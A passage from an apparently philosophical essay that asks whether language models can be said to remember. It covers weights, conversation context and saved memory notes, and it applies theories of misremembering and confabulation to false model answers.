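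If a model learned from a children's story that a hippo sang at a picnic, "the model remembers that a hippo sang" can be read as a true statement about the story. Readers can easily miss that the statement is only about the story, because a model's answer doesn't usually show whether it came from a newspaper or a novel.

Whether a report of remembering is true also depends on its tense. Once Ben Cole replaces Ana Ruiz as mayor of Larkford, nobody can remember that she *is* the mayor, but a resident can still remember that she *was*, and perhaps a model can too, because Cole's appointment doesn't change the past. The model's mistake on Wednesday is to give an answer from its training data as if it were still true.

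### Prompts and saved notes

Machine learning researchers use "memory" for more than what is in the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting state, written during training or use, that the system can later access and that steadily influences its output. The paper distinguishes memory in the weights, memory in the current context, memory in external stores, and what it calls procedural or episodic memory. Under this definition the stored information need not be true, but something must have written it there, so the definition also refers to the past.

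Suppose a user tells a model that she is vegetarian and later asks for a recipe in the same conversation. The earlier message is still part of the prompt, so the model can suggest a vegetarian dish without any change to its weights. The model seems to be reading the message rather than remembering it, but most programs also save the activations they computed from the message so they don't have to compute them again. Those activations are states that the message left behind, which is more or less what Martin and Deutscher meant by a trace. If the program deletes them and reads the whole conversation again, the answer will be the same apart from tiny rounding differences. So whether the model remembers or rereads may depend on whether engineers set up the program to save activations.

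In one respect, a conversation comes closer to episodic memory than training does. The model processed the user's message, so "the model remembers her saying that she is vegetarian" is about something that happened to the model, whereas it never saw Larkford's bridge.

When the conversation ends, the model retains nothing from it unless the developers later train on it. Products with a "memory" feature store information outside the model instead. In a typical design, a program saves a note such as "the user is vegetarian" and adds it to the prompt of a later conversation. *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) describes early versions in which software agents kept summaries of past interactions or stored them as lists of numbers that a program could search by meaning.

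*Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examines a more recent system, MemPalace, named after an ancient technique in which people memorise things by imagining them in the rooms of a building. Its developers claim 96.6% "Recall@5" on a test of long-term memory. "Recall" has yet another meaning here, since the score normally measures how often the search finds the right stored item among its top five results. A language model could still give a wrong answer after reading that item.

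Martin and Deutscher describe a student who can't remember some chemical formulae, so he writes them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. They say he remembers what he inscribed but not what he read in the book. A model with saved notes seems to have an even weaker claim to remembering, because it doesn't remember writing them and is more like someone who has forgotten last summer and reads about it in a diary.

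The creatures with metal boxes suggest a different answer. Being connected to the box is how they remember, and they don't have to consult it and then work out what happened. Andy Clark has argued that a man with Alzheimer's disease could remember by means of a notebook if using it became automatic enough. Someone might say the same of the model and its notes together, since the program adds the notes before the model begins to answer. But the model processes a note the same way as any other text in the prompt, including text that somebody else wrote, so the note seems more like the diary than the box.

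The table shows where "remember" fits, assuming that what is remembered was or is so.

| Source of the answer | Epistemic theory | Causal theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fits facts the model has known since training | Fits facts learned in training, but not the events they describe | Doesn't fit, because the events aren't from the model's own past |
| Earlier messages in the prompt | Fits if the model has known what they state since it processed them | Fits if saved activations count as a trace | Doesn't fit if the model is only rereading |
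| Saved notes | Doesn't fit the model alone, which learns the fact again each time | Doesn't fit the model alone, but may fit the model and its notes together | Doesn't fit the model alone, because the information comes from outside it |

A note can also be wrong. If the user was joking when she said she was vegetarian, neither the model nor the product remembers that she is, even if the program saved exactly what she said.

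### Misremembering and confabulation

Psychologists have long studied two ways in which people seem to remember things that didn't happen. In one kind of experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. In another, experimenters lead adults to remember getting lost in a shopping centre as children, although they never did. Robins calls the first error misremembering, because people retain information from the list and get a detail wrong. She calls the second confabulation, because they retain nothing from the supposed event.

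The claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago resembles misremembering, because it fits what a model has learned about him, just as "sleep" fits the list. The claim that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is closer to confabulation, because it draws on nothing the model has learned about her.

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, objects that Robins's definitions leave out people who confabulate and happen to be right. For example, someone in the shopping-centre experiment might really have got lost there, forgotten it completely, and then imagined it at the experimenter's suggestion. Michaelian proposes classifying errors by whether the memory is accurate and whether the process that produced it is reliable. To separate remembering from relearning, he also asks whether the process is internal to the person.

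Both schemes were designed for memories of events, but it is instructive to apply them to a model's answers.

| Answer | Robins | Michaelian |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, from a learned fact about her | Remembering | Remembering, if the process is reliable |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | Misremembering | Misremembering, if the process is reliable |
| Kye Ji-Su is South Korean, from the sound of her name | Not remembering, though true | Remembering if such guesses are reliable, true confabulation if not |
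| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Robins's scheme fits better here because it separates the answer about Lindgren from the guess about Kye Ji-Su, as the experiments on recall and shortcuts do. Michaelian's scheme could count both as remembering.

Researchers have started to use similar words for false model output, but they define them differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a false answer a confabulation if the model keeps giving it no matter what researchers change short of retraining it, and suggests that the relevant memory is either absent or inaccessible. It calls a false answer a semantic illusion if the model gives it despite having the relevant information. Under the paper's definition of confabulation, a model could confabulate about a fact that its weights contain, as long as nothing short of retraining brings the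 fact out, whereas for Robins confabulation requires that nothing was retained.

The paper mentions models that lack current information as a clear case of confabulation. This seems wrong in the example of the mayor of Larkford. A woman back from a year abroad may say that Ana Ruiz is the mayor because she remembers that Ruiz was the mayor and wrongly assumes that nothing has changed. She isn't making anything up.

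In medicine, confabulation also includes false explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with brain damage who give plausible but false reasons for their actions and sincerely believe them. It suggests that language models may do something structurally similar when they explain themselves, though calling a model sincere would assume that it has beliefs. If a user asks a model where it learned when a bridge opened, it may name the local newspaper because such news usually appears there. The newspaper may have been the source, but if nothing in the weights records this, the model doesn't remember learning the date there.
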